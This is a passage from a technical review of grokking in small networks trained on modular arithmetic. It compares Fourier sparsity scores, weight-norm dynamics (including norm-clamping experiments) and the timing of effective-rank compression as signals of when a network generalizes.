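They then removed neurons one at a time. When they removed the lowest-IPR neurons first, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell, while accuracy on the test pairs and the correct training examples stayed high. When they removed the highest-IPR neurons first, test accuracy fell and the network kept reproducing the corrupted labels. IPR, which is computed from the weights alone, could therefore be used to identify the neurons that generalize. This is better evidence for the measure than a rise in IPR that coincides with generalization, although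 it comes from a network whose solution researchers already understood.

With enough weight decay, the low-IPR neurons almost disappeared, and the network answered most of the corrupted training examples with the true sum. Batch normalization, which rescales the neurons' outputs during training, had a similar effect on accuracy without changing the IPR distribution much. It left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their outputs.

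### How sparse is a finished network?

Nanda and colleagues list final Gini coefficients, computed on norms, for 21 networks they trained with weight decay. These networks are variations on the main experiment, separate from the five main runs.

| Networks | Key frequencies | Gini of W_E | Gini of W_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–90% of pairs used for training (6 networks) | 2–5 | 0.62–0.80 | 0.77–0.91 |
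| Two layers (5) | 3–5 | 0.55–0.68 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Modulus 53 (5) | 3–4 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.68–0.80 |
| Modulus 109 (5) | 4–5 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.82–0.86 |

Overall, scores range from 0.55 to 0.80 for W_E and from 0.68 to 0.91 for W_L. If the frequencies outside the key ones all have equal norms, as in the earlier example, even a score of 0.55 means that the key frequencies hold about 97% of the total squared norm.

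W_L was sparser than W_E in all 21 networks. This may be because an embedding can keep frequencies that the neurons don't use, as the main network's did with frequency 31.

The final score is a poor guide to how a network reached it, since the networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs never grokked but ended up as sparse as the others. The score also doesn't rank finished networks by quality. Among the two-layer transformers, one with a test loss of 0.065 had a W_E score of 0.66, while one with a test loss of about 0.000001 had 0.59. Networks can also generalize without sparsity, as Nanda and colleagues found when they trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

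*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* uses a simpler score, the share of the embedding's squared strength that lies in its five strongest frequencies. With modulus 97, an even spread across frequencies would give about 10%. The study compares a transformer with two MLPs, one with the standard network's ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, and one with GELU neurons, a smooth variant.

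| Network after grokking | Share in the top five frequencies | Steps between memorizing and generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with GELU | 74.7% | 26,000 |
| MLP with ReLU | 75.6% | 80,000 |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 12,000 |

The two MLPs ended up equally sparse, although one took three times as long to generalize. The preprint suggests that attention makes the transformer sparser, but the evidence is weak. Each network was trained only once, and the transformer also had a different optimizer and weight decay from the MLPs. One of the transformer's five strongest frequencies is 0, the constant term, so it uses only four waves. The transformer's 98.5% fits the figures of Nanda and colleagues. In the table of ratios above, a share of 99% corresponds to a Gini of 0.66 on the norms, which is in the middle of their range for W_E.

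For operations such as multiplication, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes other Fourier scores.

### When does the score rise?

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the Gini coefficients of W_E and W_L stayed fairly flat during memorization. They rose slowly during circuit formation and then sharply during cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The curves had the same shape in the four other runs.

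Most of the rise in sparsity happens during cleanup, when test loss drops. Excluded loss had been climbing for the previous 8,000 epochs. Over that time, the Gini coefficients increased slowly and did not clearly show how much of the circuit was already in place.

The Gini coefficient probably rises sharply during cleanup because it depends on how strong the key frequencies are relative to all the others. During circuit formation, the network still holds its memorized answers, which keep the score down if they are spread over all frequencies. In the example above, five frequencies each have three times the norm of any other and together hold nearly half of the squared norm, but the Gini coefficient of the norms is only 0.14. The score can rise much further only when the other frequencies shrink, as they do in cleanup. Nanda and colleagues also interpret the sharp increase as the clearest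 sign that the network is removing its memorized solution.

Weight decay alone can't produce this rise, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the pattern of frequencies. The gradient has to sustain the key frequencies while the others decay. At the settings of the main run, weights that the gradient doesn't sustain shrink tenfold in about 2,300 epochs. If the key frequencies held steady while the others decayed at that rate, the ratio would rise from 3 to 30, and the Gini of the norms from 0.14 to 0.66, in about half the length of the cleanup phase. This is only an illustration, but ordinary decay is fast enough to make the curve look sharp.

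The IPR's steepest growth also comes late. Gromov plotted the average over neurons during a run with AdamW and described four stages: the IPR grew slowly from the start of training, sped up around the time of grokking, grew fast after test accuracy had already reached 100%, and then leveled off somewhat below the value for his exact solution. In a similar network trained with weight decay, Doshi and colleagues found that the average IPR rose throughout training. The early growth is a signal, but it is gradual, and the steep growth comes too late to give a warning.

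The 2026 preprint *Topological Signatures of Grokking* reports that dominant frequencies emerge during grokking in the embedding of a transformer trained on 30% of the pairs at modulus 197. It also reports that the estimated number of dimensions the embedding vectors fill locally falls sharply at the grokking step, from 20–25 to about 5.

Truong and colleagues tracked the Gini coefficient and the weight norm in an MLP with GELU neurons. The norm peaked near step 340, while the network was memorizing, and then weight decay reduced it. As the norm fell, the Gini coefficient rose and the network generalized. They report that the Fourier features formed before the network grokked.

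That puts the features somewhat earlier than the sharp rise in Nanda and colleagues' runs. The networks differ, and some of the difference in timing may also come from the score, since Truong and colleagues use squared norms, which make the score rise earlier as a matrix becomes sparse. Truong and colleagues held the norm at chosen values in some experiments but didn't intervene on the Fourier features, so they claim only that the two changes happen in the same period.

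A late rise in sparsity also doesn't mean that the waves arrive late. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), another preprint, examines the waves' phases, or how far each wave is shifted along the list of numbers. In Gromov's exact solution, the phases of a neuron's two input waves add up to the phase of its output wave, so contributions reinforce one another for the right answer and cancel for the others. The preprint finds the same relation in MLPs with ReLU neurons, and it largely holds even when so many training answers are wrong that the network never generalizes.

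The preprint then builds idealized networks from the extracted phases. These reached 95.8% accuracy when the trained networks they were built from had 0.40%. They were also substantially accurate when built from checkpoints at which the trained network had not generalized at all. The preprint concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. Part of the solution comes from the idealization itself, which replaces any noise in the trained weights with clean waves. But the phases come from the trained weights, and a sparsity score ignores phase.

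The input weights in these networks are close to square waves, which jump between two values. A square wave contains its main frequency plus weaker ones at three times, five times and higher odd multiples of it. These extra frequencies lower the IPR from 1/2 to about 1/3, even if the neuron is perfectly periodic.

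## Does a falling weight norm signal or cause grokking?

Unlike a Fourier sparsity score, the weight norm can be computed without knowing how the network solves its task. In grokking runs with weight decay, the norm usually decreases in the period between memorization and generalization, and some researchers have argued that this decrease causes the network to generalize. Others have found runs in which the network generalizes even though the norm rises.

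### What weight decay does to the norm

In symbols, the weight norm is

$$\|W\| = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Researchers report the weight norm in different forms. Nanda and colleagues plot the sum of squared weights without taking the square root. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* uses the root-mean-square weight, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. Truong and colleagues use the norm itself, but only for the three weight matrices of their MLP, leaving out the biases.

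Norms from different studies are hard to compare. At modulus 59, the MLP of Truong and colleagues has about 88,000 weights in its three matrices and groks at a norm of about 55, or a root-mean-square weight of about 0.19. Most of the networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* grok at a root-mean-square weight of about 0.02.

If the gradient contributed nothing, weight decay at the standard network's settings would multiply the norm by 0.999 at each step, halving it every 693 steps. About 2% of the norm would remain after 4,000 steps, and 0.03% after 8,000 steps, the length of the circuit formation phase in the main run of Nanda and colleagues.

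The norm of a real network doesn't fall that far because the gradient opposes weight decay. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a network that already answers its training pairs correctly can lower its loss further by making its weights larger, which makes its scores more extreme. A falling norm therefore means only that decay currently outweighs the gradient. This can happen because the network has just memorized its training pairs and the gradient has become tiny, or because it has found a solution that needs less weight.

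### The norm during a grokking run

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup. When Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network, its norm rose to a peak during overfitting, then dropped below its starting value when the network generalized.

The weight norm's slow decline comes thousands of epochs before test loss changes, but it doesn't indicate when grokking will occur. The steep decline coincides with grokking, so it comes too late to predict it.

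Nanda and colleagues attribute both phases to weight decay. In their account, the finished Fourier circuit solves the task with less weight than the memorized answers need, so decay favors the circuit and removes the rest. A later section on circuit efficiency discusses why a general solution should need less weight.

They supported the account by changing the regularization. Their networks did not grok without regularization. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, all three runs grokked at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5, so grokking does not require a direct penalty on large weights. When they replaced weight decay with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, no run grokked at any of the three strengths they tried.

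Weight decay can also fail to produce generalization. At modulus 53, networks with a decay of 1 never generalized, although the same setting worked at modulus 113. Raising the decay to 5 made them grok. Nanda and colleagues speculate that memorizing takes less weight at modulus 53, since the whole table has only 2,809 pairs, and that decay must therefore be stronger to favor the general solution.

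### The idea of a critical norm

Omnigrok (Liu et al., 2022) contains the best-known argument that the norm itself determines when a network generalizes. Liu and colleagues trained a network while rescaling its weights to a chosen norm after every step, then recorded the training and test loss. Repeating this for many norms gives each loss as a function of the norm.

Training loss as a function of weight norm is L-shaped. It is high when the norm is too small for the network to fit the data and close to zero at every larger norm. Test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm, w_c. Above w_c, many weight settings fit the training data but fail the test.

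This gives a simple explanation of the delay. A network that starts with a norm w₀ above w_c quickly finds nearby weights that fit the training data. The gradient there is almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the network. If decay shrinks the norm at a rate γ, the network reaches w_c after a time

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

Grokking never happens without weight decay, and it happens late when the decay is weak. In AdamW, the rate γ at which decay shrinks the norm per step is the learning rate times the weight decay, or 0.001 in the standard network. At that rate, a network at twice the critical norm would need only 693 steps to reach it, far fewer than the roughly 8,000 steps between memorizing and generalizing in the standard network.

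Liu and colleagues account for extra time with a second model, in which the network also has to learn a good representation of the numbers. Weight decay first shrinks the norm until the network can barely fit its training data. The gradient then opposes further shrinking, and the network moves slowly along this boundary while its representation improves. Both phases take time proportional to 1/γ, where γ is the weight decay, so halving γ should double the delay.

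That prediction held well for the standard transformer across the roughly hundredfold range of decays that Liu and colleagues tested. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, it held only for decays between roughly 0.1 and 1. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* also reports mixed results. For a four-layer MLP, raising the decay tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000, close to the predicted ratio. Doubling the decay from there stopped the network from even memorizing the training data. For a transformer, the average delay fell from about 203,000 steps at a decay of 0.1 to 35,000 at 0.5, but it was 65,000 at 2 and 24,000 at 5. Each average comes from three runs that differed widely.

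Liu and colleagues also changed the norm directly. They induced grokking on MNIST by starting with larger weights than usual and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. They almost eliminated grokking on modular addition by reducing the transformer's weight norm to 0.8 times its usual starting value and holding it there. Training and test accuracy then rose together.

In their modular addition experiments, Liu and colleagues held the weight norm down throughout training. When Truong and colleagues instead started an MLP at a low norm and let it train freely, its norm drifted back up and it grokked at about the usual time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, summarizes Liu and colleagues' work as showing that one can induce or eliminate grokking through the norm at initialization, which is too simple for modular addition.

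### Is the norm the same whenever a network groks?

If there is a critical norm for grokking, networks that grok at very different times should have similar norms when they grok. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* tested this with six networks trained on addition modulo 97, recording the root-mean-square weight every 2,000 steps.

| Network | Weight decay | Steps between memorizing and generalizing | Root-mean-square weight at grokking |
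|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, GELU | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 |
| MLP, GELU | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 |
| MLP, ReLU | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer | 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer | 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 |
| Smaller MLP, GELU | 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.0695 |

The first five networks all have a width of 512. They grokked at an average value of 0.0219, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 14.5%. The smaller MLP, with a width of 256 and two layers instead of four, grokked at about three times that average.

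The preprint emphasizes that the ReLU network grokked at almost the same norm as a GELU network but took 6.9 times as long. However, those two networks used different weight decay. Compared with the GELU network that had the same decay of 0.0005, the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long. The preprint's point still holds, since the norms of these two networks differ by only 7%.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks from the 14.5%. Each network was trained only once. All six norms fell quickly towards a low plateau, and the networks grokked near the bottom of the fall. A network whose norm has nearly stopped changing will have about the same norm whenever it generalizes, so the values could be similar without a threshold. The two transformers have the highest and lowest values of the five, and the one with stronger decay grokked at a norm 37% lower than the other.

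Truong and colleagues measured the weight norm at grokking more carefully, in MLPs with one hidden layer and GELU neurons, with 12 to 16 runs per setting. They defined grokking as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 90%. At modulus 59, the norm at that step was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. In runs with a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold, but the norm stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

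The value is constant only within one setup. It was about 49 with a weight decay of 3, 55 with 1, and 63 with 0.3. It also rose with the modulus, from 42 for modulus 29 to 67 for modulus 97. Using it as a reference therefore requires first seeing other runs with the same architecture, modulus and weight decay grok.

### Holding the norm fixed

A norm that is nearly constant at grokking could cause generalization or be a by-product of the same training process. Truong and colleagues tested this by fixing the norm. They first measured the norm at grokking, ‖W‖_c, in unclamped runs. In new runs, once the network had memorized its training pairs, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at ρ‖W‖_c, with ρ ranging from 0.85 to 1.30. Each clamped run had the same starting weights, training pairs and early training as its unclamped control, so any difference came from the clamp.

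If grokking required the norm to fall to ‖W‖_c, networks held above it should never generalize. They did generalize, at whatever norm Truong and colleagues held them, but later. These are the median grokking times over 16 runs at modulus 59:

| Held norm, as a multiple of ‖W‖_c | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.002 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,256 |
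| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 16,893 |

The times fit an exponential curve,

$$T_{\mathrm{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.5.$$

Holding the norm 10% higher multiplies the time by e^0.75, or about 2.1. A finer sweep of ten ρ values gave α = 7.64, and the formula fitted well up to ρ = 1.25. Beyond that, the delay still grows, but more slowly than predicted. Repeating the experiment at moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71 gave exponents between 7.07 and 7.92, and one shared value of about 7.5 fitted all four. At modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 memorized but did not grok in the time allowed, so a norm can also be too low.

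The length of the run affects what such experiments appear to show. At a multiple of 1.30 and a learning rate of 0.001, none of the networks grokked in the first 20,000 steps, but most had grokked by 30,000. With a limit of 20,000 steps, the high norm appeared to prevent grokking, and Truong and colleagues had concluded this in an earlier report.

This exponential law is consistent with the logarithm in the formula of Liu and colleagues, which describes a network whose norm is free to fall. In that case, doubling the initial norm adds a fixed number of steps. The exponential law applies when the norm is clamped, so the network must reach the general solution at that fixed norm.

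The repeated rescaling itself probably doesn't cause the delay, because Truong and colleagues also rescaled the runs at ρ = 1.00 at every step, and those runs grokked at about the same time as free runs. The ρ = 1.00 runs are also evidence against a simple threshold, because they were at the critical norm from shortly after memorization and the median run still needed 4,077 steps to grok.

When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times ‖W‖_c, and then let training continue freely, the grokking time stayed within about 15% of the control because the optimizer soon brought the norm back to its usual course. Holding the norm fixed at values in a narrower range, from 0.90 to 1.15 times ‖W‖_c, changed the time by a factor of 7.3. The delay therefore depends on the norm the network has over thousands of steps.

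It is less clear that the clamp does anything weight decay could not. Decay shrinks all three matrices by the same factor, and the clamp then rescales them all by one factor, so the two nearly cancel. In effect, the clamp replaces decay with a version whose strength changes at each step to keep the norm constant. Truong and colleagues accept that holding the norm low is indistinguishable from stronger regularization. They claim that holding it high is different, because no weight decay they tried produced grokking at such high norms with such long delays.

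But the decays in that comparison ran only from 1 to 8. They themselves measured a norm of about 63 at grokking for a decay of 0.3, the same as in the runs clamped at 1.15, so weaker decay can evidently reach at least part of the high-norm range. On sparse parity, they found that weaker decay reaches the same slow, high-norm states as the clamp.

### Networks with normalization layers

Most transformers contain LayerNorm, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size before the next layer uses it. Doubling the weights that feed into a LayerNorm hardly changes its output, so the size of those weights has little effect on what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect the total norm to track generalization.

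In a one-layer attention network with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total weight norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as they changed the share of pairs used for training. The norm of the unembedding matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm and so sets the size of the answer scores, varied by only 3–5%. Clamping any single group of weights, including the unembedding, delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two.

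Without LayerNorm, the exponential law returned and was steeper. The critical norm was about 37. Networks held at 0.85 times that norm grokked at step 718, those at 1.00 at step 6,608, and those at 1.15 at step 73,966 (medians over 16 runs). The exponent is about 15, so holding the norm 10% higher multiplies the time by nearly five. The standard network of Nanda and colleagues also has no LayerNorm, so this case is more relevant to it than the one with LayerNorm. The transformers in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* do have LayerNorm, which may be why their total norms at grokking were the outliers among the five wide networks.

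### Grokking while the norm rises

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained an MLP on 40% of the pairs modulo 97 with one of three penalties on the weights. These were the ordinary ℓ2 penalty on squared weights, the ℓ1 penalty, and the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and favors low rank. The network grokked with all three. With the ℓ1 penalty and no weight decay, the ℓ2 norm rose after memorization and test accuracy did not suffer, so a falling ℓ2 norm could not have signaled grokking in that setting.

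One explanation comes from a theorem about training with a small penalty of strength β on some property of the weights. At first the gradient of the loss is much larger than the penalty's, so the network fits its training data close to where it started. Once the loss is near zero, the penalty takes over and gradually reduces that property, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate. If weights that fit the data and have a low value of the property also generalize, the result is grokking. On this account, weight decay is one of several penalties that can lead to grokking, and the weight norm falls because it is the property that weight decay penalizes. The theorem assumes a condition on the loss at the starting weights and covers only plain gradient descent with small α and β, so it does not apply directly to AdamW.

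The ℓ1 result conflicts with that of Nanda and colleagues, whose transformers never grokked with an ℓ1 penalty. They suggest that this penalty favours using few neurons, which makes it harder to spread the Fourier algorithm over many. The penalty's strength may also matter, since their weakest setting was 1 and the theorem of Notsawo and colleagues requires a small penalty. A penalty that is too strong can stop the network from fitting its data. The architectures also differ, and no experiment separates these explanations.

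In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) reports grokking in image and text classifiers at norms outside the expected range. According to Truong and colleagues, this included runs without weight decay in which the norm increased. Golechha concludes that norms usually correlate with grokking but do not cause it, and proposes three other measures, including the sparsity of the neurons' outputs, that correlate with it better on these datasets. These findings are strong evidence against any claim that grokking always needs a falling norm, but weaker evidence against the clamp experiment, which concerns modular addition in networks without LayerNorm.

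Another objection is that the norm matters only through the size of each update relative to the weights. The same update turns weights with a small norm further than weights with a large one, so a high-norm network learns more slowly in relative terms. Truong and colleagues attribute this view to Lyle and colleagues (2025), who call this relative size the effective learning rate and found that raising it speeds up feature learning.

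The clamp experiment shows that the relative size of updates cannot fully explain grokking time in these MLPs. If only that size mattered, raising the learning rate in proportion would make up for a higher norm. At a norm multiple of ρ = 1.30 and a learning rate of 0.008, each update is roughly six times as large relative to the weights as at ρ = 1.00 and a learning rate of 0.001, so the network should grok sooner. Instead, it took 16,893 steps, compared with 4,077. The learning rate still matters, since raising it eightfold at ρ = 1.00 cut the grokking time by a factor of 3.2.

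Most of the disagreement comes from differences in setting:

| Setting | Regularization | Norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP or one-layer attention network without LayerNorm, modular addition (Truong and colleagues) | Norm held fixed | Constant | Groks later at a higher norm |
| Attention network with LayerNorm, modular addition (Truong and colleagues) | Weight decay | Total norm at grokking varies | Groks, and only the unembedding norm is steady |
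| MLP, modular addition (Notsawo and colleagues) | ℓ1 penalty | Rises | Groks |
| Image and text classifiers (Golechha) | None in some runs | Rises in those runs | Grok |

### What an observer can infer from the curve

In a network trained on modular addition with weight decay and no LayerNorm, when the weight norm peaks and begins to fall, memorization is probably over and decay has begun to outweigh the gradient. The norm alone is not enough to tell whether a circuit is forming. Decay also acts on memorized answers, as in the modulus-53 networks that never generalized at a decay of 1, so the norm should also fall in some runs that never grok.

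The norm tells an observer more if they have records of earlier runs with the same architecture, modulus and weight decay. A norm well above the value at which those runs grokked suggests that generalization is still some way off. But the norm changes slowly near the end. Truong and colleagues found that it fell by less than 2% while test accuracy climbed from 80% to 95%. An uncertainty of 1–2% in the critical value can therefore leave a wide range of possible grokking times.

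A norm that stays high is a reason to train for longer before concluding that the network will not generalize, because the delay before generalization grows steeply with the norm. A rising norm is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on which property of the weights the training procedure penalizes. Under weight decay it usually means that the network is still memorizing, but under an ℓ1 penalty it can accompany generalization.

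## Does the rank of the weight matrices shrink before or after the network generalizes?

Like the weight norm, effective rank usually falls during a grokking run. *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yunis et al., 2024) reports that the transition to generalization coincides with the discovery of a low-rank solution in the weights. A longer paper, *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel et al., 2024), reports a consistent bias in training across image classifiers, image generators, speech recognizers and language models, and shows that weight decay strengthens it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the strongest claim about timing. It reports that the drop in validation loss coincides with low-rank solutions appearing in all the weight matrices at once, in both modular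 arithmetic and image classification, and that neither grokking nor low-rank weights occur without enough weight decay.

The timing of the drop in rank determines how it can be used as a signal of generalization. A drop that comes first can be used to predict generalization, while one that happens at the same time can be used only to confirm it. If rank falls later, a network can already generalize while its matrices still look high-rank.

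The rank of the embedding matrix does not always shrink. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) studies MLPs trained on modular arithmetic with a learned embedding E in front of the first weight matrix W. The rank of E stayed largely stable during training, while the ranks of W and the product EW fell. EW can lose rank even when E does not, because the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor. If W maps some of the embedding's directions to zero, the product loses them even though E still contains them.

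These networks were also trained differently from the standard one, with small batches of pairs and weak weight decay, between 0.001 and 0.005. When a number was missing from a batch, its embedding got no gradient and only decayed. Truong, whose embeddings did compress, considers the disagreement unresolved until someone compares the two setups with the same modulus, architecture and training procedure.

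### Three ways to count directions

Studies of rank in grokking use at least three formulas. Effective rank, as Roy and Vetterli defined it in 2007, starts by dividing each singular value by their sum:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The sum inside the exponential is the entropy of the shares p_i, which is large when many singular values have similar shares. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, each share is 1/k, the entropy is ln k, and the effective rank is exactly k.

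The second formula is the same except that it squares the singular values first, so p_i = σ_i²/Σσ_j². The third, stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, preprint, October 2026) mainly uses the unsquared effective rank, while Truong mainly uses the squared one.

The choice of rank measure makes a large difference. Take a matrix with 97 singular values, the most that the embedding can have at modulus 97. Let ten of them equal 1 and the other 87 equal 0.1. The 87 small values make up 47% of the sum (8.7 of 18.7), and the unsquared effective rank is 54.6. After squaring, they make up only 8% (0.87 of 10.87), and the effective rank is 15.7. The stable rank is 10.87/1, or 10.9.

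The next table shows how the three numbers change as the 87 weak values shrink and the ten strong ones stay at 1.

| Size of the 87 weak values | Effective rank, unsquared | Effective rank, squared | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 86.2 | 51.3 | 17.8 |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| 0.01 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three measures fall from 97 to 10, but at different rates. When the weak singular values reach 0.1, the stable rank has fallen 99% of the way, the squared effective rank 93%, and the unsquared effective rank only 49%. The choice of measure could therefore shift the estimated time of compression by thousands of steps in the same run.

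The stable rank is also sensitive to the largest singular value. If one of the ten strong values doubles to 2, the stable rank drops from 10.9 to 3.5, although no singular value has shrunk. The squared effective rank falls only from 15.7 to 12.4, and the unsquared one from 54.6 to 50.8.

### The embedding keeps compressing after grokking

Truong tested the claim that low rank coincides with generalization by training networks far past the transition. The main networks were MLPs with a learned embedding, trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps. As in the clamp experiments, Truong held the weight norm of each run at a fixed multiple ρ of the norm at which unclamped runs grok. Truong defined the onset of generalization as the first step at which median test accuracy reached 90%, and tracked the squared effective rank of the embedding.

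In the addition runs that grokked fastest, the effective rank fell from about 50 at the onset to about 7 at the end. In the slowest, it fell from about 10 to about 4. At every norm where the embedding compressed, the value at the onset was 3 to 5 times the final one.

Networks with similar effective ranks at the onset of generalization can also end up with different ones. The runs held at ρ = 1.00 and ρ = 1.05 had effective ranks of 46 and 48 when they grokked. After long training, the rank was still 42 in the ρ = 1.00 run but had fallen to 12 in the ρ = 1.05 run. The ρ = 1.00 run never fully generalized, as its test accuracy stalled near 99%.

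The clamp did not cause the later compression, which also occurred with ordinary weight decay and a free norm. In those runs, the median effective rank fell from 37 at the onset to 18 for addition, from 35 to 18 for multiplication, and from 23 to 3 for parity, a task without modular arithmetic. Stable rank also fell after the onset in the addition runs, but by a smaller factor, 1.4 to 1.7 compared with about 2.5 for the squared effective rank.

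Truong dated the compression to the first step after the onset at which the effective rank had completed 90% of its remaining fall. The median delay after the onset was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. The delay drops to about 11,000 steps with an 80% cutoff and rises to about 25,000 with a 95% cutoff.

This delay cannot be negative, because the clock only starts at the onset. It shows when compression ends, and a matrix that had done most of its compressing before the network generalized would still have a positive delay. Truong therefore also computed the share of the total fall that was complete by the onset:

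$$\text{share} = \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{onset}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{final}}},$$

where r is the effective rank of the embedding. This comparison used free weight decay and up to 60,000 steps, and it changed one part of the transformer at a time.

| Network | Share of the fall complete by the onset | Effective rank at the onset, relative to the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | about 1.5 times |
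| MLP | 0.66 | about 1.5 times |
| The same transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | about 3.2 times |

Adding only LayerNorm moved most of the rank reduction from before the onset of generalization to after it, so the order can depend on an architectural detail unrelated to modular arithmetic. Truong cautions that this experiment used few seeds (random starting points), so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

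It isn't clear why LayerNorm has this effect. One possible explanation is that it makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, so the network can answer correctly before its embedding has settled. Truong set the criteria for this explanation in advance and tested it on a transformer that rescales only the embedding vectors. That network completed 0.90 of its compression by the onset, like the network without normalization, so insensitivity to scale alone does not explain the delay.

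Truong also trained the transformer without LayerNorm for longer, at seven clamped norms and six strengths of weight decay. For both the embedding and the unembedding, the effective rank at the onset was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. For the embedding, the median delay until compression was nearly complete was about 27,000 steps, or 0.63 times the grokking time. These estimates leave out the 5 of 21 clamped runs and 4 of 18 free runs that did not reach 90% test accuracy.

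Stopping training too early can give a misleading final value for the effective rank. In MLPs trained with a weight decay of 0.5, the embedding's effective rank was about 22 when the networks grokked and stayed there for a while. Then the weight norm roughly doubled and the effective rank fell to about 4.

### Timing the fall across 29 transformers

Mehendale and Chopra followed the MLP input matrix W_in more closely, in a one-layer transformer modeled on the standard network but without LayerNorm. They trained it on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs, for 25,000 steps with a weight decay of 1. They ran 30 seeds and saved the weights every 250 steps. One seed never grokked. The other 29 all fitted their training pairs within 250 steps, but the onset of grokking, defined as 95% test accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000.

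This spread helps separate two explanations. If the matrices compress in response to memorization, they should do so at about the same step in every run. If compression is tied to generalization, its timing should vary with the onset.

The effective rank of W_in falls twice, and the first fall has nothing to do with grokking. Over the first 4,000 steps, weight decay removes nearly all of the random starting weights, which spread over all directions. This alone lowers the rank to a plateau at about 60% of its starting value. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured the second drop, which is sharp and comes later.

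The steepest point of the second drop came 905 steps after the onset on average, with a standard deviation of 506 steps. It came after the onset in 27 of the 29 runs. A network that grokked 1,000 steps later than another had its steepest drop about 1,020 steps later. The gap between memorization and the steepest drop varied far more, with a standard deviation of 4,234 steps.

The second drop began an average of 1,888 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 34%. In 28 of the 29 runs, test accuracy had already reached 10% by then. About 63% of the drop came after the onset. In this network, then, compression accompanies the rise in test accuracy and finishes after it, so someone with a test set would see accuracy rise first.

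Mehendale and Chopra defined their timing measure on the first 15 seeds, and the result held when they trained 15 more. In the new runs, the steepest drop came 850 steps after the onset on average, compared with 964 in the first set.

If the decay of the random starting weights is included, 68% of the total fall in the effective rank of W_in comes before the onset, as does 78% of the fall for the embedding. The embedding figure is close to Truong's 87% for a similar transformer without LayerNorm. A good part of Truong's early compression is therefore probably the decay of random starting weights, which would happen whether or not the network generalized.

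### Networks that memorize without grokking

Mehendale and Chopra compared the 29 grokked transformers with seven runs that memorized their training pairs but did not generalize within 25,000 steps. One of the seven was the seed that failed at a weight decay of 1, and the other six used a weaker decay of 0.1 or 0.3. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank of W_in fell by 60% in the grokked networks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and by 15–23% in the other seven.

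Weaker weight decay leaves the weight matrices with higher rank whether or not the network generalizes, so the six runs with weak decay are not a clean comparison. The seventh run is a better one because it differs from the grokked runs only in its seed. Its rank fell the least, by 15%, but this is only one run.

Mehendale and Chopra compared networks at the same training steps by counting the singular directions that carry 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. At step 5,000, before any network had generalized, W_in had about 74 such directions in the networks that would later grok and 75 in the one that never did. At step 15,000, it had 22 in the networks that had grokked, 67 in those that had not yet done so, and 81 in the one that never did. The large difference in rank therefore appeared only at the transition.

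Some of the low rank in these transformers is unrelated to generalization. The query matrix W_Q ended with rank 4 in all seven failed runs, as it did in the runs that grokked. Because the network answers only at the "=" token, each of the four heads uses a single query vector, and the gradient maintains just one direction per head.

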